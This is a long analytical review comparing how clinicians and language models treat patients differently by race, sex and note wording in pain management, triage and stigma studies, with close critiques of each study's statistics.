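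In a heart-failure case, clinicians again slightly favoured the Black man. They rated their support for giving him a heart pump, to keep him alive until a transplant, at 8.21 out of 10, compared with 7.70 for a White man. The difference was well within the margin of error. A model that reproduced these averages would also slightly favour Black men.

### One answer against a split of 52% to 48%

Chatbot 1 recommended thrombolysis for the White man and refused it to the Black man, the opposite of the residents' slight preference. A model with exactly the residents' tendencies, recommending treatment 52% of the time for the Black patient and 48% of the time for the White one, would still give that pair of answers in 23% of trials (0.48 × 0.48) if a researcher asked once about each patient. In another 27%, it would recommend treatment only for the Black patient, making a slight preference look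 absolute. In the remaining half, it would give the same answer for both patients and show no gap.

Asking about more kinds of patient makes it more likely that some answers will differ by chance. If a model answered yes half the time regardless of the patient, its single answers about six patients would all agree only 1 time in 32. Kim and colleagues' general finding that the chatbots' recommendations varied with race and sex is therefore weak evidence that race and sex caused the variation. Detecting a real gap of 4 percentage points with 80% probability would have required roughly 2,450 answers for each patient.

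Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four commercial chatbots the same nine questions five times each. The chatbots' answers varied between runs, with some false claims about race appearing in only some of the five.

In the acne case, at least, clinicians and chatbots both favored men for isotretinoin, but it is hard to tell how much of the gap is bias. Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, as AJMC's conference report *Examining Dermatological Care for Transgender Patients* notes, so doctors have a medical reason to hesitate with a patient who could become pregnant. That reason does not apply to transgender women, yet 34% of clinicians chose the drug for a transgender woman, compared with 43% for a man. Kim and colleagues print the share for women as 25% in one place and 24% in another, and both figures may be wrong. The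 counts for the other three groups imply about 190 clinicians each. If the women's group was the same size, the 67 clinicians who chose isotretinoin for a woman would make up 35%, and the gap between men and women would shrink from 19 points to 7.

### What an average near zero can hide

Green and colleagues focused more on differences between doctors than on the overall gap. They gave the residents an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair Black and White faces with good and bad words. Residents who more strongly associated White faces with good words were less likely to choose thrombolysis for the Black patient and more likely to choose it for the White one.

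Neal Dawson and Hal Arkes pointed out that residents with low scores clearly favoured the Black patient, while those with high scores favoured the White patient only a little. By that reading, the supposedly biased doctors treated the two men more equally. Green, Carney and Banaji (2009), in *Response to Dawson and Arkes*, answered that they had tested whether the score predicts treatment, and that nobody should infer from their results how doctors behave at particular scores. This defends their correlation, but it also means that the 52% and 48% in Kim and colleagues' table were never meant to estimate how biased doctors are.

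The same pattern appears in the best-known study of race and pain, *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (2016). Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues surveyed 418 medical students and residents and analysed the responses of the 222 who were White, American-born and native English speakers. Each participant read about an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one in a Black patient and the other in a White patient of the same sex. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. Then they judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of which were false, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin.

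About half the trainees rated at least one false statement as at least possibly true. Hoffman and colleagues found no overall gap in pain ratings by race, but the gap depended on the trainee's beliefs (an *interaction*). Trainees who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and those who accepted fewer rated it about half a point higher. The first group also recommended the right treatment 15 percentage points less often for the Black patient than for the White patient. The standard for the right treatment came from ten experienced physicians, most of whom would have given a narcotic in both cases.

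### The synthetic twins

Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated this experiment with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They created a synthetic "twin" of each trainee by putting the trainee's age, sex and year of training into the prompt, followed by the same cases and statements. They ran the prompts 25 times. The twins matched the trainees only on those three details, and lacked the upbringing or teaching that might have led a trainee to a false belief.

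Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements, significantly more than GPT-4 (9%) or the trainees (12%). The difference between GPT-4 and the trainees was not significant. Deb and Rodman found no significant difference in pain ratings by patient race, or between the models and the trainees.

In *All Too Human*, a press release from the hospital where Rodman works, Mitchell (2024) wrote that Black patients were underassessed "across the board", whether the rater was human or AI. The paper supports only a narrower claim about raters with false beliefs, based on one odds ratio.

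Deb and Rodman sorted the ratings into high (8 or more) and low, and estimated how the odds of a high rating for the Black patient, relative to the White patient, changed with false beliefs. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that beliefs made no difference to the gap. Their estimate was 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.64. The interval excludes 1, which is some evidence of a link, but it is wide, covering reductions in the relative odds from about a third to 99%.

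The figure of 0.09 probably compares a rater who accepts all of the false statements with one who accepts none. If so, a rater who accepts 24%, like Gemini Pro on average, has relative odds of 0.09^0.24 = 0.56 compared with a rater who accepts none, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.90. This would not show that such a rater underrates Black patients, because the paper does not report the gap for a rater with no false beliefs. Among Hoffman and colleagues' trainees, that gap favoured the Black patient.

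The bigger uncertainty is whether the link exists in the models at all. Deb and Rodman analysed the trainees and the models together, and Hoffman and colleagues had already found the link in the trainees, so the trainees alone could have produced the result. Deb and Rodman write that the link did not differ between raters, but testing that requires an estimate of how race, beliefs and type of rater interact, and their published table doesn't include one. The table does compare each model with the trainees on how beliefs relate to pain ratings in general. For GPT-4 the odds ratio is 0.14, with an interval from 0.00 to 1,312.63. This interval is so wide that GPT-4 could behave like the trainees or in the opposite way, or beliefs could have no influence on its ratings.

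### False beliefs as a shared source

Even so, it is plausible that trainees and models learned the same errors from the same medical writing. Omiye and colleagues asked their four models about several of the beliefs in Hoffman and colleagues' list. All four wrongly described racial differences in skin thickness, which was the most common false belief among trainees; 22% to 42% held it, depending on their year. All four correctly denied that White people have larger brains, which at most 2% of trainees believed. GPT-4 answered correctly about pain thresholds in every run, while Anthropic's Claude cited biological differences in some runs.

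The models also recommended outdated formulas that adjust kidney or lung function for race. Doctors used these formulas for years, so the formulas are common in older textbooks and articles. Omiye and colleagues suggest that post-training on human ratings may have corrected some answers on sensitive topics where online misinformation is well known, such as the relationship between race and genetics. They could not tell why the models succeeded on some questions and failed on others, because the companies do not disclose how they train the models.

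A false belief about skin in a chatbot's answer doesn't necessarily affect its decisions about patients, though. GPT-4 could repeat an error about lung capacity and still rate two patients' pain equally. Deb and Rodman tried to connect the belief to the decision, but the intervals in their experiment are too wide to show whether the two are linked.

### Current models, without the clinicians

The largest recent test of race and pain management found almost no bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran 17 models in November 2026, some with reasoning both on and off. They used six new emergency cases and, for most models, 50 cases written by a clinician for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. Each patient was Black, White, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. Some prompts stated race and sex outright and others gave only a name,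 in case models are more careful when race is explicit. They then compared each patient with a White man in the same case.

None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. A few differences passed a weaker correction within a single model, and these favoured Black patients. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than a quarter of a point. The trainees with many false beliefs had a gap of about half a point, so these models appear less biased than those trainees. This does not show that the models are less biased than trainees in general, because the trainees' average gap was close to zero.

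The results for treatment are less reassuring. In the part of their study that tested four models on six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions on strong opioids. Hoffman and colleagues cite emergency-room records in which 57% of Black patients and 74% of White patients with broken limbs received painkillers, although the two groups reported similar pain. The six-case test could have missed a 17-point gap like this in a model.

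Young and Matthews cite an emergency-room study in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. They detected no such difference in the models. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) examines diagnosis instead. It asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to list likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case, and judged the answers against medical guidance that the first diagnostic steps should be the same for both.

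Young and Matthews did not include human participants or test the models for false beliefs, so their study does not repeat Deb and Rodman's on newer models. It suggests that the race gap in pain ratings is now very small in the models they tested, which included only small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is still unknown whether such a model would differ from today's trainees on the same cases.

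Treatment varied far more by model than by the patient's race. The clinician who wrote the 50 Q-Pain cases would have offered the low dose of an opioid in every one. Depending on the model and its settings, the White man received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, though differences in software and prompt format explain part of that range. A model at the upper end could treat every group equally and still give nearly all patients too high a dose.

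## Emergency triage: clinicians as the yardstick

In triage, a nurse decides how urgently each patient arriving at an emergency department needs care. The main American scale, the Emergency Severity Index, runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for minor complaints. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, which can delay treatment for a heart attack. Over-triage, the opposite error, takes staff and beds away from sicker people.

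Researchers who audit language models on triage usually compare the models' answers with a reference standard set by experts, or with the triage levels that nurses recorded for past patients. Neither comparison measures clinicians' bias, because the expert standard doesn't describe what clinicians do in practice. Nurses' records do describe practice, but they include each patient with only one sex and one race, so they can't show what the same nurse would have decided if only the patient's sex had been different.

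Treating the records as correct can even reward a biased model. Suppose a man and a woman arrive with identical chest pain that experts would put at level 2, and the nurse gives the man level 2 and the woman level 3. A model that copies the nurse matches both records, while a model that gives both patients level 2 matches only the man's and is marked as over-triaging the woman.

### Agreement with nurses' records

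Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three sets of patient cases. It matched 79% of the answers to practice cases from the Emergency Severity Index handbook, but only 57% of the triage levels that nurses at a Boston hospital recorded for 1,000 real patients. On Korean hospital records that experts reviewed afterwards, it matched 52%. The handbook cases describe patients in detail, while hospital records often contain little more than a short complaint and some vital signs. A nurse can also see how ill a patient looks and whether they can walk, so a model may disagree with the record because it had less information.

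When Lee and colleagues added 40 similar past patients and their recorded triage levels to the prompt, agreement with the Boston nurses rose to 68%. Triage rules differ between hospitals, and the examples probably helped the model learn local practice. If the nurses had under-triaged women, the model could have learned that from the examples too. The tests for bias by race and sex did not include these examples, so they don't show whether closer agreement with nurses comes with more bias.

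For those tests, Lee and colleagues used 190 patients from the Boston records and wrote 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 rated every version. The table shows the average level for four of the groups, and a lower number means a more urgent rating.

| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
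| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 2.33 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |

Lee and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that every model was biased and rated White men least urgent. White men had the least urgent average in only three models, and in one of those they tied with Asian men. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant difference by race or sex. The other five models differed significantly by race, and all rated Black patients as more urgent than White patients of the same sex. GPT-4o-mini and the two Claude models also rated women as more urgent than men, by 0.1 to 0.3 of a level. When the researchers asked for step-by-step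 reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's gap between White and Black men shrank from 0.46 of a level to 0.16.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a matched-case study of hospital patients in which African American patients received less urgent ratings than White patients. The five older models seem to show the opposite gap, but the human figure comes from different patients at different hospitals, and no nurse rated the 12 versions given to the models.

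### Men and women in newer models

Young and Matthews tested five newer models on the same Boston hospital's records. They gave each of 9,346 patients an invented first name, then made a copy of each record with the sex changed and a name to match. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently in 12.0% of pairs. It rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, or in about 8.2% of all pairs against 3.8%, a gap of 4.4 percentage points to women's disadvantage. The gap was about 1.7 points to women's disadvantage for Gemini 3 Flash and about 1.8 points to men's disadvantage for Nemotron 3 Super. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2 showed no clear bias toward either sex.

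The share of pairs with different ratings is a poor measure of bias here, although Young and Matthews treat a high share as a sign of it. In one condition they removed the name, age and sex, which should have left the two versions of each pair identical. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave different ratings in 11.9% of pairs, and Nemotron 3 Super in 63.5%. Most of these models' disagreements therefore seem to come from inconsistent answers to the same text. The patient's sex did affect the direction of DeepSeek's disagreements, which split evenly without the personal details. Removing those details reduced Gemini 3 Flash's share from 11.7% to 0.5%, so nearly all its disagreements were reactions to them.

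Asking DeepSeek-V3.1 for step-by-step reasoning widened the gap disadvantaging women from 4.4 points to about 8.6. The gap grew even though the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, because the share of pairs with different ratings rose to 57.5%.

Young and Matthews also cite a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, which used a language model to compare male and female versions of the same case. The female versions received a less severe rating about 2.1% more often than the male versions. This result could serve as the missing estimate of nurses' bias only to the extent that the model reproduced how nurses decide.

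### A thousand cases with 32 kinds of patient

The largest of these audits, published by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, also varied patients' income, housing, gender identity and sexual orientation. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from the New York medical school behind the study, nine models judged 1,000 emergency cases. Each case came in 32 versions with identical clinical details, and the models gave over 1.7 million answers in all.

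UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental-health assessment when a case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, while patients with low incomes were more likely to get no further tests.

These effects differ greatly in size. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) reported a smaller version of the experiment, with 500 cases and now-outdated models. The nine models together rated Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients as urgent only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than a control case with no sociodemographic details. Mental-health assessments varied much more, and the paper reports a 73% increase for homeless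 patients with GPT-4o.

An urgent rating usually helps the patient, but an unnecessary mental-health assessment may not, and it could distract from a physical illness. It is hard to say how much of the increase is bias. Homelessness may be a reasonable ground for asking about mental health, and a doctor who saw it mentioned in a short case might ask too. That reasoning is much weaker for a patient whose case mentions only that he is bisexual.

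In the 2024 experiment, two physicians checked 200 of the cases for realism, and the researchers compared each model's answers with its own answer to the control case. The published study added a baseline derived from physicians. UCSF reports that the models' differences did not match what real doctors would recommend. Such a baseline can show that a patient did not need an assessment, but testing whether doctors are also swayed by the word "homeless" would require answers from doctors who saw the case with that word and from others who saw it without.

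Later tests suggest that better models have not eliminated the problem. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the four questions with GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, from May 2026, reports a test of OpenEvidence, a medical model that tens of thousands of American physicians use daily. OpenEvidence's answers on triage, tests and treatment were consistent across patient groups, but its answers on mental-health screening differed sharply, possibly because guidelines are firmer on the first three and leave less room for a patient's background to matter.

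### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes in the voice of a patient and varied each in 16 ways, including the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to choose between monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently set the reference standard using published guidelines, and they agreed closely.

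ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of its 64 emergency cases, or 52%. But these were versions of only four vignettes, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, it triaged all 128 cases correctly.

The results by race and sex are inconclusive. Among urgent and emergency cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of those with a Black patient and 14.3% of the others. The figures for women and men happen to be the same. For race, the odds ratio is 1.96, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of under-triage for Black patients could be anywhere from about half to over seven times those for the others. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to reviewers that these results do not demonstrate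 equity. No prompt described a patient as White, so the test compares Black patients with patients of unstated race.

The headline figure of 52% depends on a standard that other doctors may not share. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six other models. A physician who audited some of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged in 17% of their answers to the four emergency vignettes. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. In all of those misses, the models advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often that same day and with instructions on when to go to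 the emergency department instead.

### The chance of an emergency and the cost of missing one

A model may fail to refer a patient because it underestimates the danger, or because it gives too little weight to a missed emergency compared with a needless referral. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes to separate these two causes. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They used both sets of answers to estimate how many needless referrals the model treated as equal to one missed emergency.

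Suppose a missed emergency counts nine times as much as a needless referral, and call the probability of an emergency *p*. Keeping the patient away from the emergency department has an average cost of 9 × *p*, because it does harm only if there is an emergency. Referring the patient has an average cost of 1 × (1 − *p*), because it is wasteful only if there is none. Referral is the better choice when

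9*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/10.

A model that treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency is above 10%. The threshold falls to 5% if a missed emergency is 19 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

Suppose a man and a woman describe the same chest pain, and a model refers only the man. In the invented figures below, the model does this in one case because it assigns him a higher probability of having an emergency, and in the other because it gives more weight to missing an emergency in him than in her.

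| Source of the difference | Patient | Probability of an emergency | Weight of a missed emergency | Threshold | Referred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Man | 12% | 9 | 10% | Yes |
| Beliefs | Woman | 8% | 9 | 10% | No |
| Weights | Man | 8% | 19 | 5% | Yes |
| Weights | Woman | 8% | 9 | 10% | No |

An audit that looks only at referrals can't tell these two cases apart, but they call for different remedies. In the first case, researchers can check the probabilities of 12% and 8% against what happened to similar patients. If the woman's true risk is also 12%, the model underestimates heart risk in women, and telling it to use the same threshold for everyone will not help her. If the figures are accurate, the dispute is about whether triage should take sex into account at all. In the second case, the model treats a missed emergency as worse if the patient is a man. No medical data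 can justify that difference, and a common threshold would solve the problem.

Yamin and colleagues estimated one weight for each model and prompt, across all patients. The vignettes already vary race and sex, so estimating a separate weight for each group would show whether a gap between groups comes from beliefs or from weights. The same approach would work with people, such as Green and colleagues' residents, who judged the likely cause of a patient's chest pain and whether to treat it.

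Yamin and colleagues found that, on the original vignettes, the models were very good at telling emergencies from other cases. Given one of each, a model assigned the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. This included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, yet ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of emergencies while needlessly referring about 10% of other patients. Without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and needlessly referred 12% to 28% of other patients.

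Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from ChatGPT Health's implicit priorities rather than poor medical judgment. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies. Needless referrals did not increase, although a change of threshold alone should normally increase them, so the instruction may also have made the model's recommendations more consistent with its own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of needless referrals. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI no longer offers that version.

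The estimated weights also depend on whether a model's probabilities are right, and most of the models' probabilities were not well calibrated. If a model refers patients whose risk it estimates at 10% or more, the formula implies that it weights a missed emergency nine times as heavily as a needless referral. But if half of the patients it puts at 10% are emergencies, its decisions are only as cautious as those of a well-calibrated model that weights the two errors equally. A comparison of men and women would have to allow for this, since a model might be well calibrated for one and not the other.

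### Fifty physicians and one patient with chest pain

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, measured how physicians' decisions varied with a patient's race and gender. They showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. Half, chosen at random, saw a White man, and the other half saw a Black woman who spoke the same lines. The physicians did not know that the patient's identity varied. They answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment, then saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers.

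| Share of answers that were correct | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After GPT-4's advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The physicians did better with the Black woman, the opposite of what an earlier study using the same videos found. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching over a video call, or that this bias is not consistent. Because the two patients differed in both race and sex, the study can't show which mattered. The gap in correct answers also doesn't exactly measure a difference in how much care patients receive, since a doctor can be wrong by doing too much.

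The right answer to the triage question was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of physicians in each group chose it, so the 16-point gap seems to come from the other questions. 62% ordered a stress test within two or three days and 26% asked the patient to come back in a week, so 88% under-triaged the patient by the study's reference standard. ChatGPT Health's 52% rate comes from different cases, so the two rates can't be compared directly. But a model that falls well short of a reference standard may still do no worse than practising doctors.

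For the first two questions, every physician saw the same prepared advice, whichever patient was in the video. For the other two, they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked. Goh and colleagues had also varied the patient's race and sex in their own prompts and found no difference in what the model suggested. If all the physicians had followed the prepared advice, the gap on the first two questions would have disappeared. Instead, both groups improved by about 18 points overall, and the original gap remained. Goh and colleagues rightly present this as an improvement that did not worsen bias, but the advice did not reduce the bias either. With only 25 physicians in each group, the study could have missed a moderate change in the gap.

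The physicians and GPT-4 received slightly different versions of the case. The physicians had to notice a subtle abnormality on an image of the patient's heart tracing, while the model received a text that described it. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the patient's overall risk category would have been the same without the abnormality. The model's advice also varied over time. When they entered the same prompts in May 2024, about a year after preparing the original answers, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test that most of the physicians had wrongly chosen.

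## How the wording of a case sways doctors and models

Doctors often read a colleague's notes before deciding how to treat a patient, and two notes that report the same symptom can leave different impressions. One might say a man "still has 10/10 pain" and another that he "is insisting" that his pain is 10/10. In 2018, Goddu and colleagues tested whether such wording affects the next doctor's decisions. They wrote two versions of the notes on a hypothetical 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. The stigmatizing version used phrases from real records at the hospital where they ran the study. For example, it called the man "narcotic dependent", while the neutral version said he typically needed opioids during an attack.

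The participants were 413 medical students and residents at one American teaching hospital, and each read one version, chosen at random. On a scale of attitudes towards the patient from 7 to 35, the average was 25.1 after the neutral notes and 20.3 after the stigmatizing ones. The residents, about 180 of the participants, also chose his pain treatment. Their choices averaged 5.3 after the neutral notes and 4.7 after the stigmatizing ones, on a scale from 2 to 7 where higher scores mean stronger treatment. (These are the corrected figures, which differ slightly from those in the original abstract.)

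Stigma may also affect the care of real patients. Singh (2026), in *Deadly Stigma*, compared hospital patients just above and just below the cutoff for obesity. Providers put less effort into diagnosing those just above it, and these patients died in hospital more often, although their health was no different. Among the most stigmatizing providers, notes about patients just above the cutoff were also more stigmatizing. But a doctor's attitude could have caused both the wording and the poorer care, so only an experiment like the one from 2018 can isolate the effect of reading the notes.

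### Nine models and four stigmatized illnesses

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave similar notes to nine models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Two of the researchers behind the 2018 experiment wrote the cases, which covered sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis, and fibromyalgia, a widespread pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm. Each neutral note had a counterpart with up to 21 stigmatizing changes. Seven cast doubt on what the patient said, seven blamed the patient, and seven attacked the patient's character. The team also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, which gave 128 versions of every note.

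The models chose among four treatments, which the researchers scored by intensity. For knee pain, continuing the current plan scored 0, ordering an MRI and referring the patient to a surgeon each scored 50, and doing both scored 100. A higher score means that a model recommended more care, but not always better care, since a scan can be unnecessary.

All nine models moved towards less intensive treatment when the notes were stigmatizing, though some models' decisions hardly changed for some illnesses. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 moved most and GLM-5 least. The shift was largest for fibromyalgia and smallest for sickle cell disease. A single stigmatizing sentence had a detectable effect, and more sentences had a larger one. Expressions of doubt reduced treatment more than blame or insults did. However, the 128 versions of a note are not independent cases, so the study's significance tests probably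 overstate the certainty of its results.

The models also filled in the attitude questionnaire as if they were the patient's clinician. Their scores fell for every illness, with the sharpest drop in Gemini 3 Flash and the smallest in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Huang and colleagues conclude that the notes damage a model's underlying representation of the patient even when its treatment decision stays fair. The questionnaire can't establish that, because a model that has just read "narcotic dependent" may be repeating the opinion in the note when it answers the item on how likely the patient is to abuse drugs.

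### Whether the two effects are on the same scale

Huang and colleagues write that models "inherit and exacerbate" human biases. Their results support "inherit" better than "exacerbate", because they tested no people and did not measure treatment on the scale used in 2018.

The sickle cell case is close to a matched comparison. It reuses much of the original text and offers the same four drug doses, and both studies count the two middle doses as equivalent. But the residents' score also includes their answer to a second question, about how to adjust the treatment an hour later. The residents answered the first question before seeing the later nurse's note, whereas the models read everything at once. The attitude scores aren't fully comparable either, because the people answered seven of the questionnaire's items about their own attitudes and the models answered ten.

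The residents' gap of 0.6 points can be roughly converted to the models' scale. Their first question contributed between 1 and 3 points, so if the whole gap came from that question, it would equal 0.6 / 2 × 100 = 30 points. If the whole gap came from the second question, the figure would be zero. The human effect therefore lies between 0 and 30 points, unless the wording shifted the answers to the two questions in opposite directions. That range is too wide to tell whether the models amplify or reduce the effect. The residents' answers to the first question alone would narrow the range considerably.

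### A fair answer to an unfair note

The wording of the notes affected the models' decisions far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. Huang and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the detail has no relation to the decision) to 1 (the detail fully determines it). The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a note with 21 hostile changes differs from its neutral version much more than a note in which "White" becomes "Black". It also doesn't measure the effect of race in the sickle cell case, because every patient in that case was Black. Still, the small demographic effects are consistent with the results for pain ratings in recent models.

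In real medical records, wording varies with the patient's race. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, analysed 40,113 notes from an American medical center and found that the odds of having a negative description, such as "noncompliant", in their notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025) reports that clinicians were also more likely to imply that Black patients were untruthful or unable to report their experiences accurately.

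A model that ignores race can therefore still treat Black patients worse. Suppose 10% of White patients have a negative description in their notes, and Black patients have 2.54 times the odds of one, which works out to about 22%. If a model recommends a strong painkiller for 80% of patients with neutral notes and 60% of those with negative ones, it will recommend the drug for 78% of White patients and about 76% of Black patients. An audit that changes only the race in a fixed note would find no gap.

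### When the wording is also evidence

It is harder to decide how much of the shift counts as bias. Huang and colleagues kept the test results and vital signs identical, but some of their changes affect facts that a doctor might reasonably consider. The neutral cirrhosis note says the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months, while the stigmatizing one says he "claims" this. One of the decisions is whether to refer him for a liver transplant evaluation, and a doctor could take a colleague's doubt that he has stopped drinking as a warning.

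The fibromyalgia notes differ even more. In one, the patient is eager for a drug that would help him exercise, and in the other he refuses to exercise unless he gets a drug. The neutral version also calls him "understandably frustrated", which is sympathetic rather than neutral. The fibromyalgia case produced the largest shift, and these differences may explain some of it.

This objection has limits. In the sickle cell case, the stigmatizing note mentions that the patient's girlfriend is lying on the bed with her shoes on, which has no bearing on the dose he needs. And if clinicians doubt Black patients more readily than White ones, a reader who treats their doubts as independent evidence passes the bias on. The residents in the 2018 experiment faced the same problem, since the notes they read contained many of the same changes.

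It may also explain why one remedy worked poorly. For each illness, Huang and colleagues took the model whose treatment decisions had shifted most and had it rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding. Rewriting helped less than letting the model reason at length, and even that only reduced the shift. In rewriting, the model had to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Under those rules, it can replace an insult, but it can't turn "claims to have remained abstinent" into "has remained abstinent" without asserting something the note's author doubted.

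### Ten classic biases in older models

Doctors respond to stigmatizing words about a patient, but also to changes in wording that have nothing to do with anyone's character. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) wrote ten vignettes, each designed to trigger a known cognitive bias, and tested them on GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro, both now outdated. Each model answered two versions of every vignette, with the same clinical facts, as 500 invented doctors who varied in specialty, experience, gender and location.

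*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. This framing effect of 63 percentage points was larger than the 34 points found among physicians in earlier research. Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect and reversed some of the other biases.

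The order of the facts also affected GPT-4's answers. It always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the case opened with the patient coughing blood, but only 26% of the time when the case opened with a history of chronic lung disease. Many clinicians misjudge how far to trust a positive screening test when a disease is rare, but GPT-4 corrected for false positives in 94% of its answers to one version of this question and 93% to the other.

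GPT-4 simulated all 500 clinicians, and their invented characteristics made little difference to the results, so even a modest preference could have produced a very large gap on a single vignette. The physicians also came from separate studies, which used similar but not identical cases. The 63-point gap shows that GPT-4 was very sensitive to this pair of texts, but it is weak evidence that the model was about twice as biased as physicians in general.

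In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (2025), Wang and Redelmeier added a sentence to the prompt asking an OpenAI model to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and discussed such biases over 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

### Medical students and models reading altered cases

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison by giving people and models the same altered texts. It tested 36 American medical students and four models that are now out of date, including GPT-4. The 800 texts included patients' messages rewritten to sound more hesitant or more emotional, and others with the patient's gender swapped or removed. Students and models answered the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage the problem at home.

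Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes in tone and gender affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well an answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. But a model that answers "no" to every case scores zero because its answers don't vary, even though altering the text never changes them. The four models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources. Their low scores may therefore reflect one-sided answers rather than sensitivity to tone.

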